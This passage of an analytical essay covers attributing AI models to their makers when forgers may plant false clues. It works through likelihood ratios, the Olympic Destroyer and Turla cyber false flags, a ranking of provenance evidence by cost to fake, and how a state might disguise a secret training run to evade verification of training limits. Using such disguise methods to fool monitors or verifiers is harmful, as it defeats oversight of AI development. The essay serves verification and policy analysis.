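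A clue that is hard to plant keeps most of its value. If B's attempts to plant it would work only 3% of the time, the ratio is 0.9/0.023, or about 39. The table compares the two kinds of clue for different values of *f*.

| Chance that B tried to plant the clue | Ratio if 95% of attempts work | Ratio if 3% of attempts work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 45 |
| 1% | 31 | 45 |
| 10% | 8 | 43 |
| 30% | 3 | 39 |
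| 100% | 0.95 | 30 |

Investigators usually guess *f* from B's motives and history. Starting from even odds, an investigator who guesses 1% will end up at 97% with the easily planted clue, while one who guesses 30% will end up at 75%. With the clue that is hard to fake, both will end up at about 98%. An investigator who has evidence that is hard to fake therefore needs to know very little about B's intentions.

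It's easier to learn about *s*, because researchers can test it. They could ask a team of engineers to forge a trait, mix the forged models with genuine ones, and count how often examiners mistake a forged model for a genuine one. The result would apply only to forgers about as good as those engineers, and a well-funded state laboratory might do better.

The formula also assumes that A did not remove its own traits. In that case, with the original numbers, A's models lack the trait 10% of the time and B's lack it about 70% of the time, so its absence favours B by about 7 to 1. But if there is an even chance that A would have removed the trait, A's models lack it 55% of the time, and its absence is only very weak evidence for B.

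### Several clues from one forger

Investigators often have more than one clue, but they can multiply the ratios only if the clues are independent. Five independent clues with a ratio of 45 each would give about 185 million to one. If one forger could have planted all five, the clues aren't independent and that figure is wrong.

Suppose a forger who tries to plant the five clues gets all five right 95% of the time. The denominator is still at least 0.285. The numerator is at most 0.9, because five traits can't appear together more often than any one of them does. So the ratio for five clues has the same upper limit as the ratio for one, about 3.2. The actual ratio may well be lower. If A's models have each trait 90% of the time, independently of the others, they have all five only 59% of the time, and the ratio is about 2.1. A complete set of A's best-known traits would then be weaker evidence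 against A than a single trait.

One clue that is hard to fake is more useful than any number of easily faked ones. Suppose an investigator has one clue that a forger can plant successfully 95% of the time and another that a forger can plant only 3% of the time, and that success with one doesn't affect the chance of success with the other. Together, the two clues have a ratio of about 92.

It can be hard to tell whether a forger would have to fake two clues separately. When researchers trained OLMo on Claude's answers with every mention of Claude removed, it often picked up both Claude's writing style and its name. An investigator who counts the style and the name as separate clues may be counting one round of fine-tuning twice.

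### Olympic Destroyer

No developer is known to have built an AI model to frame another, but hackers have planted false clues in malicious software for years. The best-documented case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, by the security company Kaspersky, cites media reports that the attack shut down screens and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. The malware also disabled the gates and lifts at one ski resort.

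Within days, security companies had linked the malware to several hacking groups. Intezer Labs reported that the malware shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool from APT3, a Chinese group. But the research group Cisco Talos pointed out that APT3's tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Recorded Future, another security company, warned that although analysts can measure shared code as a percentage of bytes, interpreting the figure takes an expert.

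Other clues pointed to Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file called "evtchk.txt", and hackers linked to Lazarus had used one called "evtchk.bat" when they robbed a bank in Bangladesh. Talos also found that Olympic Destroyer and the Lazarus-linked malware both wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, a method it had seen nowhere else. But published reports had described the file names and the wiping method, so anyone could have copied them.

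Kaspersky then found what looked like proof. Microsoft's software leaves a hidden record, called the Rich header, in the programs it builds. The record lists which tools were used and how many components each one produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in Lazarus malware and matched no other file known to Kaspersky.

If coincidence had been the only other explanation, this would have been overwhelming evidence. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at one in a million, the ratio would have been 900,000. But a forger can copy a header from one file into another, so *s* was close to one. With a 30% chance that someone had tried this, the ratio would again have been about 3.

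Some of Kaspersky's researchers were suspicious because the malware didn't behave like the work of Lazarus. Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the program, whereas Olympic Destroyer contained its own password, "123". North Korea also had no obvious reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

The researchers therefore compared the header with the code. According to Securelist, the header belonged to a program built from three source files with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. But the code referred to a system file that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it started up with a routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers then built an almost identical program with Visual Studio 2010, and its header was completely different. They concluded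 that the attackers had deliberately copied the header from Lazarus malware.

On the afternoon of the attack, someone in France uploaded another version of the file-wiping component to a malware-scanning service. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built it at 10:42, more than an hour and a half after they attacked the hotels. They had removed a 60-minute delay, and this version's header looked genuine. Securelist suggests that they were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

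The match may even have been too close to be genuine. The header recorded 77 imports and specific numbers of several other components, and a different program by the same authors would probably not match every count. If only 5% of genuine Lazarus programs matched an earlier one so closely, the ratio would be 0.05/0.285, or about 0.18, so the match would favour a forger by more than 5 to 1. Securelist says the overlap seemed "too good to be true" from the start.

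Exposing the forgery didn't show who had made it. Lazarus could in theory have planted a bad imitation of its own work to make itself look framed. Kaspersky thought this unlikely, partly because the trick would have worked only if researchers were skilled enough to find the header and then recognize it as fake. Kaspersky also traced a server that controlled the malware. A reseller in Bulgaria had sold the server to someone who connected from Norway, but the Norwegian address belonged to a commercial service that hides its users' locations. The attackers' methods partly resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but Kaspersky couldn't rule out that someone was framing Sofacy as well.

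Governments gave their answer more than two years later. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed the attack on a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said the unit had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it at least 95% likely that this unit was responsible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) names two officers accused of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer, though an indictment does not prove the accusation.

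The British government didn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at the 95% figure. Talos predicted this kind of problem in 2018, writing that organisations with intercepted communications or human informants might be the least likely to share what they knew. Anyone with a copy of the malware can check that the header is fake, but the public largely has to trust the governments about who faked it.

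### Turla and the Iranian tools

Hackers can also leave a misleading trail by using somebody else's real tools. Turla, a group probably based in Russia, used two spying programs called Neuron and Nautilus. The NCSC described Turla's use of them in 2017 and 2018. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) corrected those accounts, reporting that the programs were very likely Iranian and that the Iranians almost certainly didn't know Turla was using them.

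Turla had obtained the cryptographic keys it needed to control the programs. It had also broken into the Iranian hackers' systems and taken lists of their victims, passwords, and the code for building the tools. As a result, Turla's attacks looked Iranian, Computer Weekly reported. But Turla also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian back door. This didn't fit, because whoever had installed the back doors would have known where they were.

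The NCSC presents the operation as a way for Turla to spy on more targets, and doesn't say that Turla meant to frame Iran. An investigator who considered only whether Turla had a motive to frame Iran would have set *f* too low, because *f* is the probability that B used A's tools or traits for any reason, including convenience.

### Why forgeries come apart

The parts of a genuine program are naturally consistent with each other because the same people built them with the same tools. A forger who changes one part has to make it agree with all the others. With ten features, there are 45 pairs to keep consistent, and an investigator needs to find only one that doesn't match.

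The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes other false flags that failed in this way. Lazarus once put Russian comments in its malware, but native speakers noticed that the Russian was wrong. Hackers who spied on the Peruvian military apparently tried to implicate the United States by using a stolen digital certificate that had appeared in Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities. Microsoft had already revoked the certificate, so it had no obvious practical use, and the US National Security Agency would hardly have made such a clumsy choice.

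An AI model can be inconsistent in similar ways. GLM 5.2 caricatured Claude's style when researchers gave it Claude's name, and OLMo had barely learned some of the tokens in the tokenizer it shares with EleutherAI's models. But an inconsistency shows only that the parts have different origins. The Allen Institute was just reusing a public tokenizer, but it's hard to think of an innocent reason to copy another program's Rich header.

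These cases are a seriously limited source of evidence because, as The Cipher Brief points out, a false flag that succeeds doesn't look like a false flag. The public would know of ten failures whether hackers had attempted ten false flags and investigators had exposed them all, or hackers had attempted 100 and 90 had worked. In the second case, there would also be 90 wrong attributions that nobody doubted. The known cases therefore show how forgeries fail, but we can't use them to estimate *s*.

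Forgers can also read about one another's mistakes. After the publicity about Olympic Destroyer, a careful imitator would know to use the same version of Visual Studio as the group it is imitating. Securelist suggests that the attackers may have wanted to watch how researchers responded so they could make a better false flag next time.

Consistency is still worth checking, because matching more features takes a forger more work, whether or not anyone has caught past forgers. A capable forger may still manage this easily. Investigators can make it harder by keeping some of the features they check secret, since a forger will probably focus on the published tests.

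### What makes evidence costly to fake

Anyone can write "I was made by laboratory A". *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a formal argument for why such statements can't authenticate themselves. The paper studies how language models decide what to believe, for example when a message appears to come from a calculator but a user may have typed it. If the user can write everything the calculator would write, the model can't tell from the text which of them wrote it, so a model that gives extra trust to the calculator will give the same trust to a user who imitates it.

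If the calculator adds a tag computed with a secret key, software outside the conversation can tell the two apart by checking the tag. The user doesn't have the key, so they have almost no chance of producing a valid tag.

The same reasoning applies to a model's answers about its maker, because B can train its model to answer as A's model would. If B is certain to do this and matches A's model perfectly, then *f* is 1 and *s* equals *p*. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the answer is no evidence of who made the model.

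A clue deserves more weight when something makes it costly to fake. There are four main possibilities:

- The forger may lack a secret, such as the questions and answers in a private fingerprint or the order of A's training data. This protection ends if the secret leaks, as it did for the Iranian hackers. It also ends if A publishes the secret to prove a claim, so A should keep some of its secret questions in reserve.
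- The forger may lack A's weights, which can't be copied by training on A's answers. This offers no protection if A has published its weights or someone has stolen them.
- The evidence may depend on a past event that nobody can repeat. If an independent party timestamped a record in March, a forger who starts work in June can't have put it there. Answers that outsiders saved before a dispute are useful for the same reason.
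- The forgery may be too expensive. Few developers would pay for a second pretraining run at the scale of a leading model just to improve a disguise.

The relevant cost is what the disguise adds, not the total cost of the model. B has to pretrain its own model anyway, and using A's published tokenizer adds almost nothing to the cost. Some traces of pretraining are therefore cheap to fake, even though pretraining itself is very expensive.

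### Ranking the evidence

The table lists the main kinds of evidence, starting with the easiest to fake.

| Evidence | What a forger would need | Why it can mislead without a forger |
|---|---|---|
| Identity claims | A line in the system prompt or a batch of fine-tuning examples | Most models sometimes give a wrong name |
| Chat templates, configuration files and other metadata | A text editor | Developers reuse one another's files |
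| Tokenizer | A copy of the rival's tokenizer, preferably before training starts | Several developers may share one |
| Style, mistakes and other behaviour | The rival's answers and some fine-tuning | Distillation and web text can leave the same traits |
| Private fingerprint | The owner's secret, or weights that already contain the fingerprint | It may reveal an ancestor, not the latest developer |
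| Match between individual weights | The rival's weights | Someone else may have done the later training |
| Independent records outside the model | False entries in records that several unconnected parties hold | The records may be incomplete or concern another model |

Behavioural evidence ranks fairly low because a forger can train a model to pass the tests. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes tuning weaker models to pass black-box identity tests. Ordinary imitation also weakens this evidence. If 40% of other developers' models sounded like A's for innocent reasons, the ratio would be only 2.25 without accounting for forgery. A 30% chance that B had tried to plant the style would lower it to about 1.6.

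A private fingerprint is much better evidence if A registered it before the dispute and a judge has checked that unrelated models don't match it. The forger would have to steal the secret, guess it, or start from A's weights. In the last case the fingerprint is genuine, because the model does descend from A's.

If developer A's weights are private, a close match with them means that A made the model, that A gave someone the weights, or that someone stole them. If A has published the weights, the match shows only that the model is derived from A's, and a cloud company's billing records would be more useful for finding out who did the later training.

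Evidence from outside the model ranks highest only if it comes from people with no stake in the dispute and no connection with one another. A codename or an anonymous post is also outside the model, but anyone can invent one. Server logs are better, but the company accusing a rival may be the only one that has them. Even a genuine record can fail to identify who was responsible, as Kaspersky found when the Bulgarian reseller's information led to a service that hid the buyer's location. The strongest case would combine, say, a chip supplier's invoices, an electricity company's meter readings and the testimony of former staff, because a forger would have to corrupt each source separately.

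The ranking is based on how hard evidence is to plant, which may have little to do with how hard it is to remove. A forger who wants to frame A must also hide its own traits, and the ones it overlooks may be the best evidence. Whoever wrote Olympic Destroyer copied a header that few people knew about, but left in a start-up routine from the wrong version of Visual Studio. Investigators should therefore look for details that fit A, and also for details that don't fit A and that B would have had no reason to add.

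An investigator who can only query a model through an online service may have no better evidence than its name, token counts and behaviour. One developer can fake all of these together, so the conclusion will depend mostly on the value chosen for *f*. The investigator should state that value and show how the result changes when it is higher or lower.

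## Plausible deniability and a secret training program

A state could secretly train a powerful AI model, make it look like another developer's work, and deny involvement if the model were found. No case of this is publicly known, but several proposed agreements would limit the training of advanced models, and a state that broke one would want to be able to deny it. A false flag could help only if the investigators' case depended on clues in the model and other governments wouldn't act without firm evidence of who trained it.

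### No agreement limits training yet

As of early December 2026, no known international agreement limits the size of the models a state may train. In September, the White House and China's State Council announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

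Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In any case, a state could keep humans in charge of its weapons and still train whatever models it liked.

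Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page safety accord at the White House on 29 September. It calls for strong internal controls and outside auditors but mentions no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research and limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The coalition would check compliance with the training limits by tracking AI chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He instead wants laws that would slow the most advanced development,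 and coordination between the United States and China on safety.

Other plans would restrict how companies use the chips they already have. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) mentions plans that would often limit research to less than 20% of computation. A company could break such a rule without acquiring more chips, so counting chips wouldn't be enough to enforce it.

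### The argument for deniability

Someone who thinks a false flag would protect a secret training program could argue as follows:

1. A state trains a powerful model without declaring it, as an agreement requires.
2. The model or some of its outputs come to light.
3. Investigators rely on clues in the model to work out who made it.
4. Planted clues point to another developer that could plausibly have made it.
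5. The resulting doubt prevents other governments from responding.

The false flag makes a difference only if all five steps happen. If each had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five would be about 17%. The state's overall chance of avoiding blame may be much higher, because it doesn't need the false flag if nobody finds the model.

### Whether the model would come to light

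A secret program may never release anything. The state could keep its model on guarded computers and use it for weapons research or intelligence work, leaving outsiders with no weights or answers to examine.

*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018), a study of covert action, describes a distinction British officials drew in the 1960s. In an "untraceable" operation, nobody could prove Britain was responsible, and ideally nobody would even suspect it. In a "deniable" one, there might be real evidence against Britain, but the government thought it could still get away with a public denial. A state running a secret training program wants it to be untraceable, and a false flag is useful only if that fails and the state has to settle for deniability.

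That could happen even if the state never decided to release the model. A spy might steal the weights, an employee might leak them, or the state might use the model in an operation abroad that exposes its outputs. A cautious state might therefore want to disguise the model as a precaution.

Disguising a secret model as a rival's could easily backfire. Everyone who works on the disguise is a potential witness. A state caught with an undeclared model might say that it had misunderstood the rules or that one laboratory had acted alone, but those excuses would be much harder to believe if investigators could show that somebody had deliberately planted a rival's traits in the model.

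### What verifiers would examine

Most plans for verifying limits on training don't depend on recognising a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes layers of verification based on chips, equipment outside the chips, and people. Its methods include tapping a data centre's network, measuring computation with sensors, repeating part of the declared work, and running whistleblower programs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical methods aren't feasible yet, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them.

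These methods focus on hardware because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power, and teaching the model to give a rival's name wouldn't hide either. For example, an agreement might cap training at 10²⁶ operations. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, one chip would perform about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. A run that reached the cap in three months would need about 32,000 chips. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would draw about 44 megawatts.

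However, nobody has yet built such a verification system between the United States and China. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they still disagree about AI chips and export controls. These disagreements will make it harder for them to track chips together.

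Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. They may be right, but a state that hasn't joined an agreement can still keep inspectors out, and a member might fail to declare a site. If investigators couldn't inspect the hardware, they would have to rely more on a leaked model.

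A false flag would therefore be most useful under an agreement that limited training but gave inspectors little access. Today there is no such limit to violate, and if inspectors had good access, the model would be only one of many sources of evidence.

Clues in a model could matter more if an agreement restricted how states use AI. Running a model generally takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would find less physical evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives the example of a ban on AI in nuclear systems, but leaves detecting violations of such bans to future work.

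### Whether the blame would stick

Suppose the leaked model's traits point to developer A. If A is innocent, it has training records and a strong motive to share them. Those records might show that A didn't pretrain the model without ruling out that A fine-tuned it. A might also choose to protect its secrets rather than clear its name, and investigators could easily mistake its refusal to share records for a sign of guilt.

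*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a similar problem in cyberwarfare mathematically. One of several attackers may get a chance to attack a defender. An attacker that goes ahead gains *x*, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender can't see who attacked, only a signal such as a server's location or the style of some code. Some signals are more likely with one attacker than another, and some may appear when nobody has attacked.

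Retaliating against the guilty attacker is worth *y* to the defender, where *y* is at least 0 but less than 1. Retaliating against an innocent one is worth *y* − 1, which is a loss. If the defender thinks there is a probability β that a suspect is guilty, the expected value of retaliating is

β*y* + (1 − β)(*y* − 1) = *y* − (1 − β).

The defender therefore retaliates if β is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75% sure. An attacker goes ahead if *x* is greater than the increase in its risk of retaliation from attacking. To apply this to limits on training, we can treat an undeclared training run as the attack and sanctions as the retaliation.

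The main result is that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose a clue fits states A and B equally well and never appears by mistake. If A would break the limit in 60% of its opportunities and B in 20%, there is a 25% chance that B is responsible when the clue appears. If A's rate rises to 90%, that chance falls to 18%. B then has less reason to fear sanctions and becomes more willing to break the limit.

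The researchers then let one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, it more often imitates attackers that are more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to imitate. This suggests that the most attractive AI developers to frame are those that people already suspect and whose models are easy to recognise. Publishing a reliable test for A's style may make A a more attractive target, unless the test is also hard to fool.

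Being an attractive target for framing can also help a guilty party. According to a cybersecurity book quoted by Baliga and colleagues, hackers outside China have a reason to work through Chinese computers because people will suspect China, which also helps Chinese hackers deny their own attacks. Similarly, a developer with a reputation for being framed could break the limit and claim that someone had framed it again. Investigators therefore can't clear A just because it would have been an obvious choice for a forger.

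A better test can weaken deterrence. In one example, the United States detects apparent attacks from North Korean servers, some of which are false alarms. It then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but that appears in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. An apparent attack without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates against such attacks a third of the time instead of two thirds. North Korea responds by using 33% of its opportunities to attack, up from 25%.

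A conclusive but rare fingerprint could have the same effect on verifiers, who might become too willing to dismiss cases where it is absent. The example assumes that the attacker knows about the new test, so it also supports keeping some tests secret.

### Whether doubt would prevent a response

Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was responsible. Cormac and Aldrich give reasons to doubt this. They argue that people often confuse whether others can see that a state was behind an operation with whether the state admits it. Many covert operations are fairly obvious but never acknowledged, which they call "implausible deniability". For example, Egypt's President Nasser sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s.

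An implausible denial can still be useful. Cormac and Aldrich write that Cold War rivals sometimes both kept up the fiction of secrecy because acknowledging the truth openly would have put them under pressure to escalate. Ambiguity can also delay a decision in an alliance such as NATO, whose members must agree on a response. According to an essay on the website E-IR, investigators outside government have made many of Russia's denials implausible, but this loss of secrecy has given Russia new ways to operate.

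If governments sometimes hold back even when they know who was responsible, a state may get most of the benefit by denying everything, and planted clues might add little. But planted clues could give reluctant governments an excuse not to act. A country that depended on the violator for trade might welcome any other suspect, even an unconvincing one, so investigators could correctly identify who trained the model and still fail to get a response.

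The historical evidence is mixed on whether doubt about who is responsible prevents a response. Baliga and colleagues describe GhostNet, a hacking campaign against governments and companies that researchers traced to China in 2009. The researchers warned that another state might have been operating from China to mislead them. The US government appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate, and Baliga and colleagues think fear of a false flag was a key reason. Another could have been a wish to avoid a dispute with a major trading partner.

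In other cases, governments have acted on weak evidence. In 1998, the US Defense Department discovered that someone was stealing data from military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. It initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. More recently, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude but published no evidence that it had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs.

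Governments can therefore respond without the kind of proof a court would require, so doubt doesn't reliably protect a violator. But it may still delay a response. Britain and the United States took more than two years to publicly blame Russian military intelligence for Olympic Destroyer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down partly because of how quickly AI has advanced since the summer. If progress continues at close to that speed, even a few months of doubt could be valuable to a state with a secret model.

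### Three purposes of a disguise

A state might want investigators to blame a particular rival, or just to be unsure whom to blame. It might also want a new frontier model to look like a known model adapted with little computing. Each deception would mislead a search for undeclared computing in a different way.

| Purpose | What investigators would have to believe | Effect on the search for undeclared computing |
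|---|---|---|
| Blaming a named rival | That the rival trained the model | They may look for the right amount in the wrong place. |
| Muddying the question | That several developers could have trained it | They don't know where to look. |
| Making a new model look like a copy | That someone cheaply adapted a known model | They look for far too little. |

Blaming a named rival is the hardest way to hide who made a model, because the clues have to be consistent and the rival can rebut them. Making the origin unclear is the easiest, and may take no effort. Developers already reuse one another's tokenizers and train on text from one another's models, so even an undisguised model may have several plausible makers.

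Making a new model look like a copy would mislead verifiers most about how much computation its training took. Suppose a state used 10²⁶ operations to train a model from scratch, but verifiers thought it had used only 1% as many to fine-tune a published model. Under the same assumptions as before, they would look for about 320 chips running for three months instead of about 32,000. They might not suspect that the state had broken the limit.

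Verifiers who have the leaked weights can avoid this mistake fairly easily by comparing them with the published model's weights. If they have only the leaked model's answers, they shouldn't estimate its training costs from its style or the name it gives. Abilities that the published model lacks would be a reason to suspect more training, although distillation can also add abilities cheaply.

A genuine match between the weights doesn't prove that the later training used little computation. Llemma's weights still matched Llama 2's after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. A state could start from a published model and use an enormous amount of computation to improve it. An agreement should therefore count all training after the published version, and verifiers should look for the hardware that this training would have required.

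### Who should have to prove what

Governments that suspect A have to weigh the cost of punishing an innocent developer against the cost of missing a violator. Call the first cost *I* and the second *M*, and let *P* be the probability that A is guilty. Punishing A has an expected cost of (1 − *P*)*I*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *PM*. Punishment is the better choice if

*P* > *I*/(*I* + *M*).

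If punishing an innocent developer is nine times as bad as missing a violator, governments should be more than 90% sure of a developer's guilt before punishing it. The threshold falls to 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and to 20% if missing a violator is four times as bad. The model by Baliga and colleagues uses the same rule, with *I* equal to 1 − *y* and *M* equal to *y*.

Some people think a secret training run could lead to a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* refers to experts who see a risk of human extinction. If missing a violator were 99 times as bad as punishing an innocent developer, the formula would justify punishment whenever the probability of guilt exceeded 1%. But governments would then punish many innocent developers, and anyone could get a rival punished with a fairly crude forgery. With a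 very high standard of proof, a violator could escape punishment by creating a little doubt.

The formula also treats *P* as fixed, although the standard that governments choose affects how often states break the limit or try to frame each other. It leaves out the risk that governments will stop looking for B, the real violator, once they have punished A.

A wrong accusation can harm more than the accused. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that responding forcefully to every cyberattack risks hitting the wrong party and could escalate into a catastrophic conflict. An innocent state that is unfairly sanctioned might also leave the agreement, and verifiers would then lose access to its data centres.

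A lower standard of proof makes sense for inspections than for sanctions, because an inspection does less harm to an innocent developer. In the last section's example, an easily planted clue left a 75% chance that A had made the model. That would be enough for an inspection under a 20% standard, but not for sanctions under a 90% standard.

One objection is that a violator would have less to fear if governments always settled for an inspection. In their analysis of different kinds of retaliation, Baliga and colleagues found that giving the defender a milder option can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use it instead of a stronger one. But the milder options they analyzed only punish, whereas an inspection also produces evidence. That evidence can make later sanctions more likely if A is guilty and less likely if it isn't.

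The burden of proof should also depend on who has the relevant information. A state that has joined an agreement should have to account for its large data centres, since it has the records and promised to make them available. It shouldn't have to prove that it didn't make a particular leaked model, which may be impossible even if it is innocent. The accuser should have to show that an undeclared training run took place and that the accused state was responsible.

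Refusing an inspection should count against a state if it had agreed to inspections and the inspectors can protect its secrets. If it never agreed to them, a refusal is much weaker evidence, because innocent states have military and commercial secrets too.

Governments would also do better to decide their responses in advance. When Baliga and colleagues let the defender commit to a policy before any attack, every attacker attacked less often or equally often. The best policy was to retaliate more after some signals but sometimes less after ambiguous ones. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't.

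An agreement on training could specify that unexplained chips or a credible informant would lead to an inspection, and that clues in a model would never justify sanctions on their own. A state that planted such clues might still cause an unnecessary inspection of its rival, but it couldn't get the rival sanctioned without other evidence.
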